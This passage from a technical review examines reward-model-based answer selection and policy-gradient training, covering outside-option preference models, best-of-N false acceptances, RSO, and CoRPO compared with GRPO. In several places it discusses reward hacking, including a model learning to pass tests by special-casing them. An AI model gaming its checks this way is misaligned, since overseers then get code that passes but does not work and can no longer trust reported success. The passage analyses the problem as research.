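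Annotators can also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons significantly improved reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were too similar for comparing them to be informative. They should also help with the missing zero point, because if enough comparisons link the prompts, only one constant remains free for the whole dataset, and a modest number of absolute judgements could set it. However, people may not have a stable opinion on whether a sonnet is better than an answer to a tax question.

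### Adding "none of these"

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, which Rho and Lee published in October 2025, lets annotators who see several answers to a prompt reject them all instead of picking the best one. Economists call this an outside option, like a shopper's option to leave without buying anything, and the paper's mathematics comes from economic models of such choices.

In the model, each answer has a value to the annotator, made up of a reward and some random noise, and the annotator picks the option with the highest value. Rejecting everything has a value too, which represents the standard that an answer must meet on that prompt. Rho and Lee subtract this standard from every reward, so that rejection has a reward of exactly zero. With a conventional assumption about the noise, the probability of choosing answer i out of J answers is

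P(choose i) = e^R(i) / (1 + e^R(1) + … + e^R(J)),

where R is the reward after the subtraction. The 1 in the denominator is e^0, the term for rejection.

Suppose a Bradley–Terry model assigns scores of 2 and 0.5 to a pair of answers on each of two prompts, but the rewards measured against the annotators' standard are 1 and −0.5 on the first prompt and −1 and −2.5 on the second.

| Annotator's choice | First prompt | Second prompt |
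| --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer | 63% | 25% |
| Worse answer | 14% | 6% |
| Reject both | 23% | 69% |

On each prompt, 82% of the annotators who choose an answer choose the better one. Ordinary comparisons would show only this percentage, but the prompts also differ in their rejection rates. Adding a constant to both rewards would change the predicted rejection rate, so the data now determine the constant. An answer's reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often annotators choose it and how often they reject every answer. For the better answer on the first prompt, the reward is ln(63/23), or about 1.

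A reward of zero means that an annotator shown only that answer would accept it half the time. A trainer who wants answers that 90% of annotators would accept can set the threshold at ln 9, or about 2.2. The quality this requires still varies between prompts, because people forgive a small slip in a story more readily than in a factual answer. Rho and Lee intend this, since they want the threshold to mean "good enough for this prompt" rather than a fixed amount of quality.

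The method depends on keeping rejections at their natural frequency in the data. Suppose annotators reject both answers 60% of the time and choose each one 20% of the time. A developer used to balancing training data might resample until each outcome made up a third. By Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias, every reward would rise by ln 3, or about 1.1, and a threshold of zero would pass answers that annotators accept only a quarter of the time. HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset, had a label for cases in which neither answer was valid, but its developers removed those cases before training.

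The formula also treats the answers as independent alternatives, which is a poor fit for some prompts. If two answers are almost identical and annotators would accept each one half the time on its own, the formula predicts that they will reject the pair only a third of the time. But they would probably accept both or neither, and so reject the pair about half the time. Candidates from the same model are often near copies, so a reward model trained on such pairs would tend to score those answers too low. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation.

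### More candidates, more false acceptances

Even when the reward scale has a meaningful zero, the reward model's estimates contain errors, and best-of-N selection picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. Rho and Lee count the winning answer as a false acceptance when its estimated reward is above zero but its true reward is below zero. They argue that on hard prompts, the chance of a false acceptance rises with the number of candidates.

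Adding a bad answer to a set of candidates can raise the risk of a false acceptance but not lower it. If the winner was already a false acceptance, the result is still a false acceptance, because the new answer can replace the winner only by scoring higher. If the winner was a good answer, or was rejected for scoring below zero, the new answer may outscore it and be falsely accepted. Adding a good answer could lower the risk, but good answers are rare on a hard prompt.

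If every candidate answer is bad and 5% of bad answers score above zero, the chance of a false acceptance is 5% with one candidate, 34% with eight and 81% with 32.

The argument doesn't cover very large N, because even a hard prompt eventually yields some good answers. More candidates will then reduce false acceptances if the good answers get the highest scores. But if the largest overestimates push bad answers above the good ones, as in the heavy-tailed case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, more candidates will keep increasing false acceptances.

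Rho and Lee's correction is to raise the threshold as N grows. They collect the estimated rewards of many answers to hard prompts and write F(r) for the share that score r or less. F(0) is then the share that the reward model would reject at a threshold of zero. The highest of N independent answers scores r or less with probability F(r)^N. To keep the risk from N answers equal to the risk from one, they solve F(τ)^N = F(0) for the threshold τ, which gives

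τ = F⁻¹(F(0)^(1/N)),

and they use zero if the result is negative. Statisticians make the same kind of adjustment when they run many tests and want to limit the chance of any false alarm.

The correction can make the threshold very strict. If 0.5% of single answers to hard prompts score above zero, the threshold for 32 candidates must pass only about one answer in 6,400. Estimating such a threshold takes thousands of answers, and the result depends on a few extreme scores. The method also uses the reward model to find the hard prompts, so a prompt on which the model wrongly passes many bad answers will not count as hard, and those errors will not affect the threshold.

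### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on a language model with 270 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on positive film reviews, then gave it the openings of reviews to continue. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, and any continuation scoring above zero counted as acceptable. A simulated annotator chose one of two continuations or rejected both, based on the classifier's scores with random noise added. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these choices.

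The threshold calibration used 150 generated answers to each of 500 prompts. A prompt counted as hard if a statistical test showed that fewer than 5% of its answers would score above zero, which in practice meant at most one of the 150 did. The resulting threshold was 0.26 for four candidates, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

With ordinary best-of-N and a threshold of zero, false acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, while the average true reward also rose. Both can happen because extra candidates can improve the answers to most prompts while making it more likely that a bad answer to a hard prompt is accepted. A developer who tracked only the average would have seen steady improvement and missed the rise in false acceptances.

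Rho and Lee then generated the 32 candidates in two batches of 16. After each batch, they compared the best answer so far with the corrected threshold and stopped if that answer passed. This configuration, which they call the alignment guardrail, cut false acceptances to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

The paper describes a test set of 1,000 prompts, but the counts in its results add up to 2,000 for each method. Those counts also show what would have happened with no threshold, if every winner had been kept.

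| Rule for the winning answer | Acceptable answers kept | Unacceptable answers kept | Share acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every winner | 1,613 | 387 | 81% |
| Keep if above zero | 1,539 | 210 | 88% |
| Keep if above the corrected threshold | 1,053 | 63 | 94% |

The threshold of zero rejected almost half of the unacceptable winners and only 74 acceptable ones. The corrected threshold rejected most of the remaining unacceptable winners, but also 548 acceptable ones, about a third of the total. The average reward barely reflects this loss, presumably because it includes answers that the guardrail rejected. A configuration that kept the threshold at zero and stopped as soon as an answer passed ran 22% faster than ordinary best-of-32 and made 225 false acceptances. Checking in batches therefore only saved time, and the protection against false acceptances came from raising the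 threshold.

This is a toy experiment. The model is tiny, the task is to sound positive, and the simulated annotators follow exactly the formula that the reward model assumes. Their choices are also so noisy, compared with the range of true rewards, that they would reject a perfect answer offered alone 27% of the time. Real annotators may be more consistent, but their mistakes may be less random, and a reward model can learn to repeat systematic mistakes.

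The method also selects answers for a user to read, and Rho and Lee did not train a model on those answers. Rejection does less harm in training than in conversation, since the trainer just loses an example. A trainer who adopted the guardrail would get cleaner data but probably a stronger bias towards easy prompts, as with ReST's higher thresholds.

### When most passing answers are bad

A threshold can pass mostly bad answers even when the scorer looks accurate. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are good, and the scorer passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 90 of the 100 good ones pass, and so do 495 of the 9,900 bad ones. Only 90 of the 585 accepted answers, or about 15%, are good.

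The same scorer does well on easier prompts:

| Share of all answers that are good | Share of accepted answers that are good |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Sampling more answers doesn't help, because it adds good and bad accepted answers in the same proportion. For half of the accepted answers on the 1% prompt to be good, the scorer would have to accept no more than 0.9% of bad answers.

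A relative rule does worse with this scorer. Best-of-8 on the 1% prompt finds at least one passing answer 38% of the time, and 15% of passing answers are good. The rest of the time it keeps a failed answer, which is almost certainly bad, so about 6% of the answers it keeps are good. But even a model trained on the threshold's selections would learn mainly from bad answers.

Repeated training can then hide the problem. Suppose the scorer always gives the same answer the same score, and the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly. All its new answers pass, but 85% of them are bad. Further filtering changes nothing because the threshold no longer rejects any answers, and the 100% pass rate looks like success. In practice, the false passes often share a cause, such as code that special-cases the tests, and a model can learn to produce such answers more easily than it can learn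 to solve the problem.

A prompt's pass rate can give some warning of false acceptances before training begins. Under this scorer, a prompt with no good answers would have a pass rate of 5%, and the prompt with 1% good answers has a pass rate of 5.9%. A trainer who had measured the scorer's false-pass rate could drop prompts with pass rates close to it. This would remove many false acceptances, but also most of the hard prompts.

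The film-review results also depend on the mix of prompts. The guardrail passed 66% of acceptable winners and 16% of unacceptable ones. Of the winners it passed, 94% were acceptable, because most winners were acceptable to begin with. If only one winner in ten had been acceptable, the same pass rates would have lowered that share to 32%.

### How far to trust the ranking

A ranking avoids the problem of the zero, but best-of-N relies heavily on the reward model being right about the very best candidate. Liu and colleagues object that keeping the top few of N candidates leads to reward hacking because it "trusts the reward model too much without any regularization". Their alternative, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), makes the degree of trust adjustable. It accepts each candidate with probability

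e^((reward − highest reward) / β),

where the highest reward is that of the best remaining candidate for the prompt. Suppose three candidates score 3, 2.5 and 2. With β = 0.5, RSO accepts them with probabilities of 100%, 37% and 14%. With β = 5, the probabilities are 100%, 90% and 82%, so selection is close to random. As β approaches zero, only the top candidate survives, and RSO becomes ordinary best-of-N.

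Unlike a pure ranking, this rule accounts for the gaps between scores, so two candidates that nearly tie for first place both have a good chance of acceptance. But the rule is still relative, so the best candidate is always accepted, even when every candidate is bad.

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 candidates per prompt from a 770-million-parameter model, used RSO to choose eight, and formed pairs from those eight. An 11-billion-parameter reward model labelled the better answer in each pair, and the language model trained on the labelled pairs. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying as an assistant. The reward model agreed with held-out human choices 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on replies.

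On the summaries, β = 0.5 worked best of the four values they tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5). This supports a softer rule than best-of-N, but it is weak evidence about reward hacking, because they measured success with the same reward model that had selected the data. Hacking at β = 0 would probably have produced a high score from that model and a low score from an independent one. The softer rule may instead have worked better because it provided more varied training pairs.

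A better sign of over-trust comes from a test that added tournaments to RSO. In a tournament, winning answers go on to further comparisons, so the training pairs lean towards answers with high rewards. Adding the tournament raised the win rate from 92.4% to 93.4% when judged by the reward model used for selection, but lowered it from 71.9% to 71.7% when judged by a separate, larger language model. The drop is tiny, but it fits the pattern in ReST, where people did not prefer the variant with the highest reward.

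Liu and colleagues also ran simple versions of RAFT and ReST with the same starting model and reward model. For RAFT, they trained on the best answer to each prompt. For ReST, they rescaled the rewards from 0 to 1 and trained on every answer above 0.7. The table shows how often a separately trained reward model preferred each method's output to the dataset's target text.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies |
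| --- | --- | --- |
| ReST, threshold 0.7 | 46% | 30% |
| RAFT, best answer per prompt | 69% | 40% |
| Pairs from random candidates | 78% | 59% |
| Pairs from RSO candidates | 82% | 59% |

The relative rule beat the absolute one by a wide margin on both tasks. A difference in strictness may explain much of the gap. If RAFT chose from the same 64 candidates, it applied up to 3.2 nats of selection, as much as a threshold that only 4% of answers pass, and the 0.7 threshold may have been far more lenient. ReST also normally raises its threshold over several steps, but this version used only one step. The result shows that a single moderate threshold can be a poor choice with a learned reward model, but not that thresholds are worse in general.

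RSO's lead over RAFT is also weak evidence for RSO's sampling method. Training on pairs of random candidates, with no selection by reward beforehand, already beat RAFT by 10 points on summaries and 19 on replies. RSO's sampling added four points on summaries and less than one on replies. Human raters saw a larger benefit from the sampling on summaries. Given one output from each of three methods, they chose RSO's 48% of the time, compared with 10% for training on random candidates and 21% for training directly on the original human preferences.

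Whether a reward model is good enough depends on how the trainer uses it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. Perfect ranking isn't enough for policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. If the likely answers of the model being trained have nearly equal rewards, the training signal is weak and learning can be arbitrarily slow.

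They showed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They compressed the gaps between its scores to make a second reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave likely answers nearly the same score. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. Within six passes over the training data, the perfect ranker raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models. Accuracy still mattered over longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

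High ranking accuracy is a good reason to trust best-of-N but a poor reason to trust an acceptance threshold, because a threshold also depends on the scores' actual values.

Real reward models are far from perfect rankers, and selecting from many candidates exposes this. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, tested best-of-32 selection with 14 scorers, one of which used only the length of the answer. The five benchmarks covered science, mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following, and all had answers that a program can check. Each of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark had about 500 questions. In 30 combinations, the scorer did worse than always choosing the same sample number, such as the seventh answer to every question.

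An answer's sample number is unrelated to its quality, but Viola's baseline is a little harder to beat than a random choice because it uses whichever of the 32 numbers turned out best in hindsight. With 500 questions, luck alone could put that number up to four or five percentage points above a random choice. Even so, in 43% of cases, picking the highest-scoring of 32 answers beat a random choice by less than that small margin or did worse than random.

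Viola also checked which statistics best predicted a scorer's best-of-32 performance. The share of answer pairs within each question that the scorer ordered correctly was a better predictor (rank correlation 0.86) than the correlation between scores and correctness across all questions (0.64). This makes sense for a relative rule, because adding a constant to one question's scores changes the overall correlation but not the answer selected.

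For a threshold or a pool ranking, that constant can determine whether a prompt contributes any data, and a test that only compares answers to the same prompt cannot detect it. *Poolwise* (2026) examines whether such tests predict the quality of answers selected across prompts. It measures how much reward scores vary between prompts and within them, and compares this with the corresponding variation in human ratings.

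## GRPO and CoRPO: when a failed answer beats its group's average

RAFT and ReST either train on an answer or drop it, while GRPO can also make an answer less likely. With pass/fail rewards, GRPO never reinforces a failure, but these rewards don't measure partial progress. *Learning from Failures* (2026) notes that when a group contains a success, all its failures get the same negative advantage, however close they came. Graded rewards can give a near miss more credit than a hopeless attempt, but GRPO then reinforces the near miss whenever its reward is above the group's average.

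Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, propose a small change to GRPO that rules this out. The name stands for Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization.

### A wrong verdict with a positive advantage

Their example comes from training a verifier, a model that judges answers. The verifier reads a question with two answers, one right and one wrong, and rates each as −2 (surely wrong), −1, 1 or 2 (surely right). Its reward depends on the rating gap, the right answer's rating minus the wrong answer's.

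| Rating gap | Verdict | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or 4 | Right answer clearly higher | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | Right answer slightly higher | 0.5 |
| 0 to −2 | A tie, or wrong answer slightly higher | −1 |
| −3 or −4 | Wrong answer clearly higher | −2 |

On one Python question, the verifier rated the right answer −1 and the wrong answer 1. The gap was −2, so the reward was −1. The group's average reward was −1.125, so this mistaken verdict had an advantage of −1 − (−1.125) = +0.125.

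Coding groups had eight attempts. If seven scored −1 and one scored −2, for instance, the average would be −1.125. All eight verdicts would be wrong, but GRPO would reinforce the seven that scored −1. GRPO normally also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.33, which would raise the advantage of those seven from 0.125 to 0.38.

In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the samples were failures with a positive advantage. Garg and colleagues call the batch representative but give no figures for later batches. The share probably falls as the model improves, because a failure can only beat its group's average when that average is low.

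### A floor under the baseline

CoRPO sets the baseline to the group average or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is larger:

baseline = max(correctness threshold, group average).

The verifier experiment uses a threshold of 0, which separates verdicts that favour the right answer from ties and mistakes. The −1 verdict therefore gets an advantage of −1 − 0 = −1. The table compares the two methods on three groups of eight, without dividing by the standard deviation.

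| Rewards in the group | Average | Reward of one answer | GRPO advantage | CoRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven at −1, one at −2 | −1.125 | −1 | +0.125 | −1 |
| Seven at −1, one at −2 | −1.125 | −2 | −0.875 | −2 |
| One at 0.5, seven at −2 | −1.69 | 0.5 | +2.19 | +0.5 |
| One at 0.5, seven at −2 | −1.69 | −2 | −0.31 | −2 |
| Five at 1, two at 0.5, one at −1 | 0.625 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
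| Five at 1, two at 0.5, one at −1 | 0.625 | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

In the first two groups, the average is below the threshold, so CoRPO uses the threshold as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is then absolute, depending only on its own reward. Garg and colleagues call this the correctness-seeking regime. In the third group, the average is above the threshold, so CoRPO's advantages are relative to the average, the same as GRPO's. In this quality-seeking regime, a correct but hesitant verdict can get a negative advantage because the others were better.

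The floor also reduces the advantage given to a rare success. In the second group, the lone correct verdict gets an advantage of 0.5 under CoRPO, compared with 2.19 under GRPO. Early in CoRPO training, about 70% of samples used the threshold as their baseline, and positive advantages contributed only about 0.3 times as much to the training loss as negative ones. This ratio stayed near 1 under GRPO. By the end of CoRPO training, only about 20% of samples used the threshold.

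Garg and colleagues give a second argument for the floor. GRPO estimates the model's expected reward on a prompt from a handful of attempts, and about half the time the estimate is too low, which makes every advantage in the group too high. They measured this by sampling 128 attempts at each of 80 tasks and then drawing groups of eight. CoRPO never set the baseline too low on medium or hard tasks, but on hard tasks it set every baseline too high. GRPO's errors cancel on average, so the argument depends on Garg and colleagues' view that overestimating advantages does more harm than underestimating them, because it commits the model too early to whatever it has found.

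The floor needs a threshold that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. In the verifier task, the trainer can set one because the trainer knows which answer is right. For an AI judge that scores answers from 0 to 10, Garg and colleagues suggest a threshold near the score at which a well-calibrated judge would pass an answer, and also near the model's average reward on medium-difficulty prompts. These two values could be far apart, and the second depends on the model, as ReST's thresholds did. Even in the verifier task, a tie counts as a failure, so a verifier that reports a tie because it cannot tell which answer is right gets −1, unless the trainer gives abstention its own reward.

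### The verifier experiment

Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on either 4,890 coding examples or 3,507 maths examples. They trained one model with GRPO and one with CoRPO on each set, then tested all four on 196 coding and 157 maths comparisons, with 16 attempts at each. In the table, pass@16 is the percentage of comparisons that a model got right at least once, and mean@16 is the percentage of all its attempts that were right.

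| Trained on | Tested on | Pass@16, GRPO | Pass@16, CoRPO | Mean@16, GRPO | Mean@16, CoRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Coding | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Maths | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Maths | Maths | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Maths | Coding | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

Models trained with GRPO did better on the subject they were trained on, and models trained with CoRPO did better on the other subject. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO learns reasoning that transfers, while GRPO overfits.

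The gaps are too small to support this. The 1.3-point lead in maths pass@16 is about two comparisons out of 157, and a score near 90% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Garg and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. All four rows fit the same pattern, but they come from only two pairs of training runs.

Results also changed a lot during training. On hard coding comparisons, the coding-trained GRPO model's pass@16 fell from 87.0% midway through training to 81.7% at the end, while CoRPO's rose from 75.6% to 80.9%. The gap shrank from 11.4 points to 0.8, so differences of one or two points may depend on when training stopped.

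Pass@16 is also a poor measure for this task. A verifier that chose both ratings at random would rate the right answer higher 37.5% of the time, so it would be right at least once in 16 attempts on 99.9% of comparisons. A high score can just mean that the model's ratings vary between attempts. Mean@16 is more informative, and by that measure CoRPO lost about 1.5 points on the subject it trained on and gained 1.5 or 0.2 points on the other.

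The results by difficulty are also hard to explain simply. Garg and colleagues trace the coding-trained GRPO model's advantage on coding mainly to medium-difficulty problems, where its mean@16 was 93.1% against CoRPO's 88.8%. But among the maths-trained models, CoRPO did better than GRPO on medium-difficulty maths problems (79.1% against 75.2%) and worse on hard ones.

CoRPO did worse with a finer rating scale. Its mean@16 on the subject it trained on fell from 56% with four possible ratings to 37% with integer ratings from 0 to 10. Garg and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak training signal from small amounts of partial credit, and they used the four-point scale for the main comparison.

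### Should a failure ever get a positive advantage?

CoRPO is based on the principle that a failed answer should never get a positive advantage, but the mathematics of policy gradients gives a reason to doubt this. A model's expected reward on a prompt is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward. Moving probability from an answer that scores −2 to one that scores −1 raises that sum. If the rewards reflect what the trainer wants, it is therefore correct to reinforce the less bad answer.

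Choosing a different baseline doesn't change this on average, for the same reason as with pass/fail rewards. If ∇ log(probability) is the direction that makes a sampled answer more likely, a baseline b that doesn't depend on the answer contributes

b × average of ∇ log(probability) = b × ∇(sum of all probabilities) = b × ∇1 = 0.

The baseline cancels out, so a trainer could subtract −1.125, 0 or 100 and get the same expected update.

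Suppose a verifier can give only three verdicts on a prompt, with the probabilities below, and it produces the group of seven −1 verdicts and one −2 verdict. The model computes a raw score for each verdict and converts the scores into probabilities. The last two columns show how far each method would move the raw scores with a learning rate of 1.

| Verdict | Reward | Probability | Change under GRPO | Change under CoRPO |
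| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken | −1 | 86% | +0.875 | +0.74 |
| Badly mistaken | −2 | 13% | −0.875 | −0.83 |
| Right | 1 | 1% | 0 | +0.09 |

CoRPO gives all seven −1 verdicts a negative advantage, yet that verdict becomes more likely. The −2 verdict loses more probability relative to how common it is, and most of that probability goes to the −1 verdict because it is the most common alternative. With a learning rate of 0.1, the −1 verdict rises from 86% to 87.9% under GRPO and to 87.7% under CoRPO. The right verdict falls from 1% to 0.94% under GRPO and to 0.96% under CoRPO. Giving failed answers a negative advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that failures become rarer.

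Both methods' baselines depend slightly on the sampled answers, because each answer is included in its own group's average. In a group of eight, one answer contributes an eighth of its reward to that average. Without the division by the standard deviation, either method's expected update is the same as in ordinary reward maximisation, except that the gaps between rewards are reduced by at most an eighth.

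An experiment with pass/fail rewards supports the theory. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced GRPO's group average with a fixed baseline of 0 or 1. With a baseline of 0, training only reinforces correct answers, and with a baseline of 1 it only penalises wrong ones. On science questions, both variants reached about the same single-attempt accuracy as standard GRPO, whether trained on eight problems or 1,024. If changing the sign of so many advantages makes so little difference, the small gaps between CoRPO and GRPO are unsurprising.

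Maximising expected reward can make right answers rarer, as it did with the right verdict in the example. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this effect can be much larger. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training with exact gradients raises the expected reward at every step but first drives the probability of the best answer almost to zero, and recovery can take exponentially many steps. A penalty for moving away from the starting model does not prevent this. Best-of-N sampling from the starting model would find the best answer within a few attempts.

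Since these gradients are exact, a different fixed baseline would not help. Huang and colleagues instead strongly penalize moving away from a reference model and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest version of the model being trained. Each stage then makes a small improvement without losing the best answers. They prove that this works for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO.

### What changes with small groups and large steps

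One defense of CoRPO is that the cancellation holds only on average, while training uses a limited number of small groups. In the three-verdict example, a group of eight contains no right verdict 92% of the time. GRPO leaves the right verdict's raw score unchanged in such a group, because the group's advantages sum to zero. CoRPO's advantages there are all negative, so it shifts some support from the sampled verdicts to the unsampled ones, including the right one.

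When one correct verdict appears alongside seven −1 verdicts, GRPO raises its raw score by 1.75 and CoRPO by 1.06. CoRPO thus relies more on frequent small adjustments, and GRPO on rare large ones. If the model reached the correct verdict by luck, a large adjustment could reinforce both the verdict and any poor reasoning behind it.

The floor can also add noise. In this example, all eight verdicts score −1 in about 30% of groups. GRPO makes no update for these groups, while CoRPO would make the −1 verdict less likely and the −2 verdict more likely, only because the worse verdict was not sampled. Garg and colleagues avoid this by discarding groups in which every reward is the same, but less extreme versions of the problem remain.

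CoRPO also changes the size of updates. In the group of seven −1 verdicts and one −2 verdict, the absolute values of the advantages sum to 1.75 under GRPO and 9 under CoRPO. Garg and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work which found that baselines mainly control how aggressive updates are. They compared the two methods at only one learning rate, so the effect of the floor cannot be separated from the effect of step size.

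Clipping is another reason why baselines can matter. Trainers often reuse a batch for several updates, and PPO and GRPO then use clipping to limit how far each update can change a token's probability. The limit applies to increases when the advantage is positive and to decreases when it is negative. Changing the baseline can change an advantage's sign and therefore which limit applies, so the baselines no longer cancel. However, clipping cannot explain CoRPO's results, because Garg and colleagues made only one update per batch, and clipping has no effect on the first update (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *GDEPO*). Rahman and colleagues also trained on fresh samples, and warn that clipping could produce differences in other experiments.

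Some independent evidence supports CoRPO's heavier use of negative advantages. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether updates during training moved a model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. In PPO and GRPO, updates from positive advantages consistently did, while updates from negative advantages moved the model away from those answers. They interpret this to mean that negative updates keep the model exploring. One of their improved versions of GRPO strengthens negative updates as more groups contain only successful answers, whereas CoRPO relies on negative updates most at the start.

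Other evidence points against training on failures from hard prompts. In *EFRame*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) took 20 extra samples whenever a model's first attempts at a geometry problem all failed, and trained only on the correct ones. When they included the failures, performance on the training problems improved considerably, but test performance barely changed. They suggest that the many failures outweighed the few successes.

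### Why the objection does not rescue best-of-N training

A defender of RAFT could make the same baseline argument, since RAFT also reinforces the best of several failed answers. The argument holds for one small step on fresh samples, because training on each group's highest-scoring answer then raises an expected reward based on an answer's rank within its group instead of its score.

But best-of-N training also discards the size of the reward. In CoRPO's example, GRPO gives a −1 verdict an advantage of only 0.125 before any division by the standard deviation, whereas best-of-8 would train on a −1 verdict at full weight. If all eight verdicts scored −1, GRPO would learn nothing from them, but best-of-8 would still train on one of them.

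Filtering methods also usually make many updates on the selected answers before sampling again, and each update makes a selected failure more likely. Under GRPO, a failed answer loses its positive advantage once better answers raise the group average, so later updates can make it less likely again. A filtering method can make this correction only when it next samples, and a single-round method never does. An absolute rule with a suitable threshold doesn't need the correction, because it would not have selected the failed answer.

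### When a length or format bonus decides

Trainers often combine correctness with smaller rewards for brevity, formatting or avoiding repetition. In *EFRame*, Wang and colleagues describe how, when every answer in a group is wrong, the correctness rewards are all equal and the smaller rewards alone determine the advantages. A wrong answer can then get a positive advantage just for being short. The same happens when every answer is right, and a correct answer can get a negative advantage for being long.

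Making the bonus small doesn't solve this under standard GRPO. Suppose four wrong answers earn 0 for correctness and length bonuses of 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0. The average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The shortest wrong answer gets a larger advantage than the +1 a correct answer gets when half the attempts in its group succeed. Making every bonus a hundred times smaller would leave the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

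A CoRPO-style threshold of 0.5 would give these four answers advantages of −0.46, −0.48, −0.48 and −0.50. Shorter answers would still be favored slightly, but only in proportion to the bonus. The trainer would also have to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation, because that division would turn −0.48 into about −34. The threshold works only if every bonus is too small to lift a wrong answer above it.

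Large side rewards can also cause problems in mixed groups. Yan and colleagues trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A valid proof received a reward of 1 and an invalid one −1. Length and repetition could each add or subtract nearly 1, and all three rewards had equal weight. A valid proof that was long and repetitive could therefore total nearly −1, while an invalid one that was short and varied could total nearly +1.

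They let correctness determine the sign of the advantage and the side rewards determine only its size. They rescale the side rewards within each group to a score s between 0 and 1. A valid proof gets an advantage of s, and an invalid one gets −(1 − s). In a group where every proof is invalid, the tidiest attempt gets 0 and the untidiest gets −1. As in the three-verdict example, making the untidy failures less likely can still make the tidy one more likely, even though it never gets a positive advantage. Once enough of a group's proofs are valid, the method returns to GRPO's usual calculation, much as CoRPO does above its threshold.

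The table compares versions of one eight-billion-parameter model, Goedel-Prover-V2. The results for the trained versions are averages over ten runs.

| Training | MiniF2F, proved | MathOlympiadBench, solved of 360 | PutnamBench, solved of 644 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 84.6% | 60 | 25 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 61 | 27 |
| GRPO with side rewards | 83.2% | 59 | 24 |
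| Sign set by correctness | 85.3% | 62 | 31 |

Adding side rewards to GRPO left the model slightly worse than before training on all three benchmarks, though it shortened the model's output. On MathOlympiadBench, outputs averaged 14,900 tokens, compared with about 28,700 when correctness was the only reward. When correctness set the sign of the advantage, outputs averaged 15,600 tokens and the model solved more problems.

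The two GRPO versions used the same mix of training problems, so the evidence that side rewards did harm is fairly strong, although Yan and colleagues don't report how much the ten runs varied. They trained the corrected version on a mix with more hard problems, 30% instead of 20%, which may account for some of its lead. The results also don't separate groups in which every proof failed from those in which a tidy invalid proof outscored a valid one.

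*EFRame* (Wang et al.) takes the simpler approach of using only pass/fail rewards where possible. This removes the bias towards short or neatly formatted failures, but it also removes any credit for partial progress, and a group in which every answer fails provides no training signal.

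## Maths prompts on which every attempt fails

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times, and a program that compares final answers marks every attempt wrong. With pass/fail rewards, GRPO then gives every attempt an advantage of zero, a correctness filter keeps none of them, and a rule that must return one answer per prompt picks one of the wrong answers at random.

Failed attempts at the same prompt may differ a great deal. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts, all of which GRPO treats alike. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ended after one failed call. The other three ran code for the maximum of eight turns and settled on a flawed algorithm.

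### How common all-wrong groups are

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four answers while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K. Every answer was wrong in 54.75% of the groups and right in another 14.5%, so 69% gave no reward signal. Best-per-prompt selection from these groups would have picked a wrong answer more than half the time.

The formula p^G + (1−p)^G gives the chance that all G attempts at a single prompt get the same score, where p is the pass rate on that prompt. Using the model's average pass rate of about 25% gives only 32% for groups of four, which is too low because pass rates vary widely between prompts. For example, if a model always solves one problem and never solves another, every group has a uniform score, but the formula gives 12.5% at the average pass rate of 50%.

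Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found the same pattern in 24,998 groups of eight from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In about 65% of the groups, all eight scores were the same, compared with the 9% that the average pass rate predicts. Xin adds that many trainers penalise movement away from a reference model, and this penalty can still change the weights when every advantage is zero, although the update then contains no information about the problem.

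### RAFT, Reinforce and GRPO on the same problems

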